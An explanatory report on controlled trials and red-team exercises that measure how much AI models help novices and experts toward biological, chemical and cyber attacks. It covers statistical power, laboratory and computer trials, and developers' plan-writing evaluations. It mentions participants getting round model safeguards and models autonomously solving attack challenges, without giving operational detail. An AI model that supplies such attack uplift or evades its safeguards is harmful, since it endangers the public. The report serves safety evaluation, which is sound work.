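Call the success rate p1 in the internet-only arm and p2 in the AI arm. With n people in each arm, chance alone makes the observed difference between the arms vary around the true one, with a standard error (a measure of typical random variation) equal to the square root of [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ n. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for improvement, a result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a 90% chance of passing that mark, the true difference must be a further 1.282 standard errors above it. These two numbers are z_a and z_b. Setting p2 − p1 equal to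 their sum times the standard error, and solving for n, gives:

n per arm = (z_a + z_b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p2 − p1)²

Based on its pilots, Active Site expected 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the three core tasks. With those rates, the required sample size is 8.56 × 0.393 ÷ 0.0467, or about 72 people per arm. The team planned for about 75.

Only 6.6% of the internet-only arm actually completed the core tasks. If an AI system doubled that rate to 13.2%, a trial would need about 350 people per arm (8.56 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436) to have a 90% chance of detecting the improvement. The table adds two cases with even lower starting rates.

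| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | about 72 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | about 350 |
| 2% | 6% | 3 | about 410 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | about 2,500 |

A trial has little power to detect uplift when few people succeed in either arm, because even a large relative improvement amounts to a handful of extra successes, which chance could easily produce. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

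The closer a hazardous task comes to what an attacker would have to do, the fewer novices will finish it, and the harder it is for a trial of affordable size to detect uplift. Researchers can choose an easier task, but then the result may not apply to the hard one. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots to better estimate the baseline completion rate, or longer trials to give more people time to finish.

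*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field can mislead later work. A one-sided test at that level would raise the 72 people per arm to about 125, and the 350 to about 600. The stricter level makes sense for a company that wants to advertise its product's benefits, but it is less suitable for safety decisions, where missing a real effect could do far more harm than a false alarm. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether following its guidelines improves research.

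### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

Suppose that 5 of 76 people succeed in the internet-only arm and 10 of 76 in the AI arm. Twice as many people succeed with AI, but the difference is not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI arm's favour would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The AI arm would need 13 successes for the usual test for small numbers to give a significant result.

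"Not significant" therefore means only that the trial has not ruled out chance. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects are reasonably compatible with the data. In this invented example, the risk ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 5.6, so AI might have hindered people slightly or made them five times as likely to succeed. Active Site's real trial found no significant effect on its primary outcome, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That result is hard to reconcile with AI tripling the success rate, but it is compatible with AI doubling it.

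To show that a model adds little, a developer should state in advance the largest uplift it would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that figure. Failing to find an effect is not enough. This also takes a large trial. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, researchers would need about 240 people per arm for a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of 6.6 percentage points.

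Milestones help because more people reach them than finish the whole task. If 30% of the internet-only arm reach a milestone and AI doubles that share, 43 people per arm are enough to detect the difference. Active Site set a milestone for each task, such as transferring the cells successfully once instead of three times. Most of the milestones came fairly late in the work, so Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and compared how far people got.

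Progress through the steps is weaker evidence of danger than a finished product. An AI system might get people quickly to a stage where nearly all of them fail, which would raise the milestone results without producing more successes. But eight weeks is an arbitrary limit, and someone who has got further by then may finish in the tenth week. Milestone results are most useful when researchers also know what share of people who reach a given step usually finish.

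### Difficulties peculiar to AI

Unlike drugs, AI models change during a trial. Active Site's AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The whole arm received the new models together, so the comparison between the arms remained fair. But the result describes access to a changing set of models, and nobody can attribute it to any one of them. Some practitioners proposed to Paskov and colleagues that developers keep a fixed version available to researchers, but that version may be out of date by the time the results appear.

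People in the internet-only arm may also use AI in secret. One practitioner expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group usually has no way to get the drug. If a fifth of Active Site's internet-only arm had secretly used AI and gained the full expected benefit, the expected gap between the arms would have shrunk from 21.6 to 17.3 percentage points. The team would then have needed about 120 people per arm instead of 72.

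Active Site lent participants laptops, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and forbade homework. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only arm admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The true number could be higher, because admitting to AI use meant confessing to breaking the rules of a job that paid a bonus. Some practitioners recommend an amnesty at the end of a trial, so that people can admit to cheating without losing money.

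People who use AI every day may refuse to join a trial that might take it away for eight weeks. Active Site, like any team running a randomised trial, had to exclude people who would not accept random assignment. Those who remain may depend on AI less, and gain less from it, than the people who stayed away. A different bias arises if people join and then quit when they learn they are in the internet-only arm. If researchers count those people as failures, the AI system looks more helpful than it is.

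A trial measures the model and its users together, so unskilled users make the results harder to interpret. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a model can often spot a problem in a photograph that a beginner could not describe. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that participants often use AI less than researchers expect, but that some rely on it so heavily that they forget they can search the web.

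A trial with untrained users measures how well people do with AI now. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that people confuse this with how well users would do after a few more years of practice. Such a trial can mislead a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the developer also needs to know how users would do with practice, especially if it cannot withdraw the model later. Most of the practitioners consulted for STREAM thought that participants in safety trials should be trained in using AI or already be familiar with it.

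It is also difficult to keep AI-written material out of the internet-only arm, because the web now contains so much of it. Active Site blocked the AI summaries in search results, but no filter can remove every page that someone wrote with a chatbot. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic has described a control group limited to "2023 level online resources", which aims to recreate the web as it was before AI text became common. That comparison suits a government that wants to know what chatbots as a whole have added, but a developer about to release a new model may care more about what that model adds to existing chatbots.

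The second comparison can hide a gradual rise. If five successive models each add 2 percentage points to the success rate, the total rise is 10 points. But a trial would need about 2,400 people per arm to detect a single step from 5% to 7%, so five smaller trials might all show no significant increase. One practitioner called this the "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can guard against it by keeping one arm on the same old baseline in every trial.

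Readers can allow for these difficulties only if they know how a trial was run. The practitioner who described the "boiling frog" problem also said that companies' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam. STREAM's appendix lists details that researchers should report, including how they chose the task, recruited people and prevented cheating, which models participants used, with which safeguards, and what training they had first. Where such details would be dangerous to publish, Paskov and colleagues suggest sharing them with a restricted group of reviewers. The public would then have to trust the reviewers' word, which is better than relying on the company's alone.

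### Cost and speed

In an essay for METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior authors puts its cost at $1.9 million. Four people needed more than a year of dedicated work to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit participants and run the sessions. The essay estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions that includes ProtocolQA, cost $2.9 million. Money is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, and the author thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials well.

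Time is a harder constraint, because no AI company could wait for a trial like this before every release. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and its results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

METR's essay proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. It argues that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there, which is true if everyone in the AI arm may use all the models, as in Active Site's trial. To learn what each model adds, researchers would need a separate arm for each one, with as many participants in each arm as the sample-size formula requires.

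The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The company can do this for a model that people use through its servers, but not for an open-weight model, because it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

One practitioner suggested a cheaper method to Paskov and colleagues. Companies often release products in stages, so researchers could compare people who already have access with those still waiting. This could work well for office tasks, where employers record output. It is of little use for studying pathogen production, because hardly anyone attempts it and those who do hide their results.

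Trials with experts would be even more difficult. Specialists are harder to recruit than students, and researchers would have to define success for work that nobody has done before. METR's essay still calls for pilots of such trials now, because a team of specialists designing something new could be a greater danger than a novice following known methods.

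## What have the controlled trials found?

In Active Site's laboratory trial, reported in February 2026, four of the 77 novices in the AI arm completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only arm. Another team reported that month that AI access made novices several times more likely to answer hard biology questions correctly. Both results can be true, because the first trial measured whether novices could complete laboratory tasks and the second measured how well they answered questions.

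### The Active Site results

The novices worked in 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The AI arm used the leading models of that summer, without safety classifiers. The completion rate was 6.6% in the internet-only arm and 5.2% in the AI arm, a risk ratio of 0.79. Hong and colleagues give a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI arm about 76% of the time.

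This does not mean that AI made people worse. Active Site's account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those results are a little more informative:

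| Task | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

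(Fourteen people in the AI arm produced enough virus, yet only four completed all three core tasks. The team supplied ready-made DNA for virus production, so people could succeed at it without having assembled any.)

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059. People in the AI arm also succeeded at it sooner. If those who never succeeded count as taking until the end of the trial, the average time was about 33 days in the AI arm and 39 in the internet-only arm, with a 95% interval for the difference of one to eleven days. Hong and colleagues conclude that AI access improved performance on cell culture. That seems likely, though it was one of several secondary results, and the success rate was significantly higher only among people who attended nearly every session.

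Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI access helps at all.

The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than a preregistered one. But it uses much more of the data, and other versions of the model gave similar overall results. It is probably the best single estimate from the trial, though five tasks is a small sample for judging what a typical task is like.

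Modest help also compounds over several stages. A ratio of 1.4 at each of three independent stages would multiply the chance of passing all three by about 2.7. That is just above the upper limit for the core tasks in the table, so the trial is evidence against an effect that large but does not firmly rule it out.

The team also measured how far people got in the last four tasks, which it divided into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI arm got through each step except the final one in DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps depend on each other. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead can persist through the later steps. In a model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

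People who used the AI models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against a simple link between more AI use and better results. But nobody assigned people to heavy or light use, and those whose cells kept dying may have asked the models more questions.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the trial. With so few successes, it had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The DNA assembly task was simpler than its real equivalent. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production, so the AI arm's lead in virus production may partly reflect its lead in cell culture. The team warns against using the results as an estimate of the worst the best models could do, since newer models make fewer errors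 and people are getting better at using them.

### Why so few people assembled the DNA

The team had expected AI to help most with DNA assembly. Based on its pilots, it had assumed that 58.5% of the internet-only arm and 85.5% of the AI arm would succeed. The actual figures were 18.4% and 15.6%, respectively.

A common explanation was that the models told people what to do, but people lacked the tacit knowledge to do it. The trial's own coding seemed to support this. In the AI arm, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA.

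In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which examined the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The first step of the task needed no laboratory skill. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and choose a method that would join them. Many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and their notebooks often showed that they then used the wrong ones at the bench.

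| Stage | Number of people, original coding | Number of people, from the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and a workable method | not coded | 29 |
| Produced the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Share who passed the hands-on stage | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

In the reanalysis, 31 of the 60 people were using a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were in the lab. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues had also reported that the models frequently got DNA sequences and materials wrong, but the count of people with unworkable plans is new.

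If better advice had given those 31 people a sound plan from the start, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have produced the correct DNA. The difference from the internet-only arm's 18.4% would just have been statistically significant by the trial's test.

But 41% is probably too high for this purpose, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this by saying the rate "could be as high as" 41%. People who noticed bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench. The notebook count uses each person's last attempt, so someone who started with the right plan, made a mistake carrying it out and then switched to a wrong plan counts as a planning failure. The published count also covers only the AI arm. People in the internet-only arm had to solve the same puzzle, so the count can't show whether the models made people better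 or worse at it than a web search would have.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models performed much worse with poorly written prompts. These findings concern the models' advice and don't show whether novices would follow better advice or could carry it out. Still, testing poorly written prompts comes closer to a novice's situation than most benchmarks do, because novices are likely to write such prompts.

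The results only partly support the tacit-knowledge explanation. Manual skill still matters, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to produce the DNA. But it was only one of two large obstacles, and models may remove much of the other as they improve. Cell culture also fits the explanation badly. It depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet over half of the internet-only arm managed it, perhaps because both arms could watch the work on YouTube.

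The trial is therefore weaker evidence about 2026 models than it seemed in February. About half of the novices who started were following a bad plan, so a better chatbot might change the results a good deal. It would have changed little if they had failed only because they lacked manual skill.

Researchers could discover this only because participants had kept notebooks and the team had saved their chats, and they still didn't discover it until nine months after the results came out. The METR (2026) essay had asked how anyone could go through hundreds of pages to notice where the models gave wrong advice.

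### Novices at a computer

The second result from February 2026 came from Scale AI, working with SecureBio and others. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They were of about the same generation as the models in Active Site's trial.

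The trial had two parts. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the web. Another 47 people, who had such a background and could program, did longer tasks that involved writing code. They typically did one task each and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

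Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) in the two groups. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the web alone and 27.7% with AI, more than the expert virologists' 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the web alone and 41.3% with AI, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, at 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison is unfair to them if the novices took longer.

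The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, they scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices with AI. One reason may be that people who know little biology can't tell when to trust a model, so they overrule some correct answers. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

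Novices with AI clearly beat the models on only one set of questions, a general test called Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and models work well together on open-ended problems. But a few participants recognised questions from this test that someone had posted online in full, so the team stopped collecting data for it early. The leaked questions may partly explain the novices' higher score.

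AI did not help with one set of tasks, a long exercise in virology design. Novices scored 58.2% with the web alone and 53.4% with AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone, including the control group, received the key scientific paper at the start, which left little for the models to find. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the team accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and models sometimes refused to help.

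The finding of a large uplift is probably sound, because it appeared in seven of the eight sets of tasks and some of the gaps were very large. The size of the uplift is less certain. The results for most of the question sets came from only ten people, and some participants had tested language models before, which could have made them better at using them than most novices.

Unlike Active Site, Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards on. For 89.6% of participants with AI, they found no sign of difficulty getting round the safeguards. Those participants didn't necessarily say it was easy, and some may have met refusals without writing about them. But the scores show that the safeguards did not prevent most of the help.

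### How both results can be right

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, participants only had to submit an answer, so when the model was right, they could copy its answer and get full credit without understanding it. In the laboratory, novices who had a correct answer still had to carry it out.

The computer tasks also came with the problem described, whereas Active Site's participants had to work out for themselves what to ask, and keep doing so for weeks. A wrong answer on a benchmark loses only one mark, but choosing the wrong DNA could waste all of a participant's later work.

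Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. In the laboratory, 55.3% of the internet-only arm succeeded at cell culture, so the risk ratio for that task could not have been higher than 1.8, even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' participants started from 5%, which left room for a much larger ratio. In percentage points the results look similar, with a rise of about 12 points across the computer tasks and about 14 points in cell culture. The similarity is partly luck, and the laboratory figure is much less certain, but the comparison shows that setting "four times" beside "no significant effect" is misleading.

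Together, the trials suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices much better answers than the web did, but that much of this advantage did not carry over to the finished product. Bad plans and poor practical skills both contributed to this loss. Neither trial shows how large the loss would be with newer models.

### Smaller laboratory studies, and the missing ones

Hong and colleagues describe other laboratory studies as rare, and as either very small or short. They count the UK AI Security Institute's work, the Los Alamos pilot and a study by Anthropic among these.

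The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants and lasted three days. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave some of them access to the web and others the web plus ChatGPT, and recorded whether each person passed a series of checkpoints, such as getting bacteria to grow. They also watched how people used the tools and equipment. With ten people split evenly, a difference between the groups would be statistically significant only if it were extreme, such as five successes out of five with AI and one out of five without. The pilot is useful for learning how to run such a study and where beginners get stuck, but it is too small to give a reliable estimate of uplift.

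AISI's better-known finding in this area, reported in December 2025 according to Hindustan Times, is that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The finding concerns only what the models can write. Active Site's novices, however, had great trouble getting a correct plan for a simpler task from models released earlier in 2025. The models may have improved in the meantime, or AISI's testers may have asked better questions.

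Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift for novices using 2026 models, or for experts using models of any year. The lack of expert trials may be the more serious gap. Hong and colleagues think experts can get more from a model than novices can, because they recognise wrong answers and know what to ask next. If so, trials with novices could underestimate uplift for the people who are already closest to being able to cause harm.

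### Attacks on computer networks

Researchers can test cyberattacks more directly than attacks with pathogens. Participants can break into a real system that the researchers have isolated, so the test relies less on a substitute task and successful break-ins are easy to count.

AISI commissioned RAND to run such a trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 157 people of varying skill and randomly gave half of them access to AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attacks, each a chain of smaller challenges. The models were from 2025 and included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

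AI access generally had no significant effect on whether participants completed a whole attack. On the two harder attacks, almost everyone failed with or without AI, so the trial had little chance of detecting uplift there. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as limited evidence that novices gain more.

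AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. In Active Site's trial, novices also got further with AI but didn't finish more often. These two trials, in different fields, suggest that 2025 chatbots were better at helping beginners start than at helping them finish.

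Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. Both comparisons may also be biased despite random assignment, because they include only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. For instance, if AI helped some slow people finish, the figures would understate how much time it saved.

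The safeguards were on in this trial. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. About a fifth of the AI group therefore lost noticeable time to refusals, which would have reduced the measured uplift.

Newer models soon surpassed these results. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAND team gave the same challenges to models available in April 2026, running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20. People with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot had almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

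Despite its title, this study had no human participants, so nobody measured how many novices could install the program, start it and notice when it was stuck. But the earlier trial provides a baseline, since novices without AI nearly always failed at the harder attacks. If even half of novices could get the program running, uplift on those attacks would be around 50 percentage points, which would easily be statistically significant.

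In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so its time and cost are too low for an attack from scratch. Nobody was defending the targets, as was also true of AISI's simulated networks, so Sperisen and colleagues call for tests against active defenders.

A security competition seems to contradict the suggestion that novices gain most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the trade publication SecurityBrief, reports results from the company Hack The Box, which compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many as elite teams without it, while less skilled teams did worse with AI. But there is no sign that teams were assigned to use AI at random, so the elite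 teams that used it may have been the strongest ones already. The results are a reason to run controlled trials with experts, but they can't replace those trials.

Fraud and persuasion also suit controlled trials, because researchers can count how many people click a link in a harmless test message, change their stated opinion or give money. Hong and colleagues say that randomised trials of AI have already taught researchers a lot about political persuasion. But if the AI system talks to the target directly, the trial measures how persuasive the system is, rather than how much uplift it gives a fraudster. To measure that uplift, researchers would have to compare the system's results with what the fraudster could achieve by writing the messages himself.

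The table sets out the trials with people that compared AI access with a control group.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Comparison | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, main result | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | Mid-2025, no safety classifiers | AI and web, or web alone | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled after the trial | The same | A "typical" laboratory task | The same | The same | Risk ratio 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible interval) |
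| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology tasks at a computer | Mostly early to mid-2025, safeguards on | AI and web, or web alone | Odds ratio 4.16 (about 5% to over 17%) | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | Three days of work with bacteria | ChatGPT | AI and web, or web alone | Too few people for a reliable estimate | None |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | Three attacks on practice systems | 2025, safeguards on | AI, or no AI | On the easiest attack, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical users | Effects on whole attacks generally not significant |

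## What do red-team exercises show?

In a red-team exercise, people simulate an adversary's attempts to use an AI system for harm. The term covers two practices that produce very different evidence. In a plan-writing exercise, participants write plans for an attack, some with the AI system and others with only the web, and specialists grade the plans. In individual probing, a specialist working alone questions a chatbot to see what dangerous material it will produce.

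A plan-writing exercise has a comparison group, so it can estimate uplift in planning. It also covers parts of an attack that laboratory trials leave out, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. But nobody carries out the plans, so the result depends on what the graders think would work.

### Two early studies

RAND ran one of the first plan-writing exercises in the summer of 2023, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). RAND formed 12 teams of three, aiming to give each a strategist, a biologist and someone who knew language models. Each team worked on one of four scenarios, playing a group such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, with a stated aim, target and resources. For each scenario, one team had only the web, and two had the web plus one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks,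 and each person could work up to 80 hours.

Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). An attack needs both its biology and its operations to work, so a plan's "viability" was the geometric mean of its scores for the two (the square root of their product). A plan that scored 5 for biology and 1 for operations got 2.2, while a plan that scored 3 for both got 3. The specialists first scored the plans alone, then met to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and then scored the plans again.

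None of the teams' plans was good enough to use. The plans' average viability was 3.52 for teams with only the web and 3.30 for teams with a chatbot, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.64). The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the exercise could have missed a moderate effect.

Refusals make the result harder to interpret. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers and getting around its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues did not test models without safeguards, so their result is weak evidence of how much the models could have helped if they had answered every question.

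The make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Three extra teams, all with chatbots, attempted one of the scenarios. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all. Chat logs and interviews showed that this team had relied mainly on careful reading of the scientific literature rather than the chatbot. Its score was probably somewhat generous, because only four specialists graded the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores.

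OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the web, and OpenAI gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. The tasks involved different agents and processes so that no participant would learn how to make a whole weapon, which meant the study could not test whether people could connect the stages. Participants had up to five hours and typically finished in about three.

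The graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it notes that the result for total accuracy would have been if tested alone.

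Experts' apparently larger gains from AI than students' could be due to their expertise or to the lack of refusals, and the study cannot separate the two. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The gain in completeness is also doubtful, because chatbots write long answers, whereas people searching the web often don't write down every detail they find.

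Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful for designing better research. That was fair at the time, and both studies tested models that are now more than three years old.

### Developers' trials since 2025

Few developers have published trials of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It listed none for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then 18 months old. The biological tests of GPT-6 Astra described earlier involved only the model.

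Anthropic describes its trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Anthropic hired the participants through outside companies, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

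The control group scored 25% on average, people with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic gives the uplift from Opus 4 as 2.53 times, which is a ratio of average scores, not a risk ratio. Every participant made at least one critical error, so nobody succeeded if success means a plan without one. Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans, but the trial did not show that it helped anyone write a workable one.

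Anthropic had decided that an uplift of five times or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the upper threshold. Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to it to rule out the danger.

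Later trials used participants with more training. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons 16 hours each to write a full protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Days allowed | Average critical errors (of 18) |
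|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview on its own | 5 runs | Not applicable | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group did not average fewer than 1.8 critical errors, the level Anthropic would have considered notable. The best protocol had two critical errors, and none was complete. But with only 12 people, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 22%.

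Users of Opus 4.6 made more errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, but this is probably weak evidence about the models, because the Opus 4.6 users had a day less and groups of ten can easily differ by chance. Mythos Preview made slightly fewer errors without a biologist than with one, which suggests that the trial mostly measured the model's own ability to write a protocol. Participants could hand in what the model wrote, much as the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial could copy a model's answers.

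Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no internet-only arm for this trial. To judge uplift, the graders had to imagine what the same person would have written without the model, so their verdict relied on their opinion about Y(0).

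The results have become harder to interpret as models have improved. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, urges the company to run more evaluations with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

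### A much larger exercise

Amazon has addressed the problem of sample size in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on 527 non-experts who planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) material. Most had taken a relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, they played a lone attacker with $7,500.

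One group used an unreleased AI model from the start, and another had only the web. A third group wrote a plan using the web on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second. At least two technical and two operational specialists graded each plan without knowing whether the author had used the model.

Amazon would call uplift "material" only if the model improved the same measure both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Both improvements had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. The 0.88-point gain among OpenAI's experts was not statistically significant, and it would also have been slightly too small to meet Amazon's rule.

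Only the radiological plans met the rule. Biology showed the least uplift. The specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, but chemistry showed no material uplift either.

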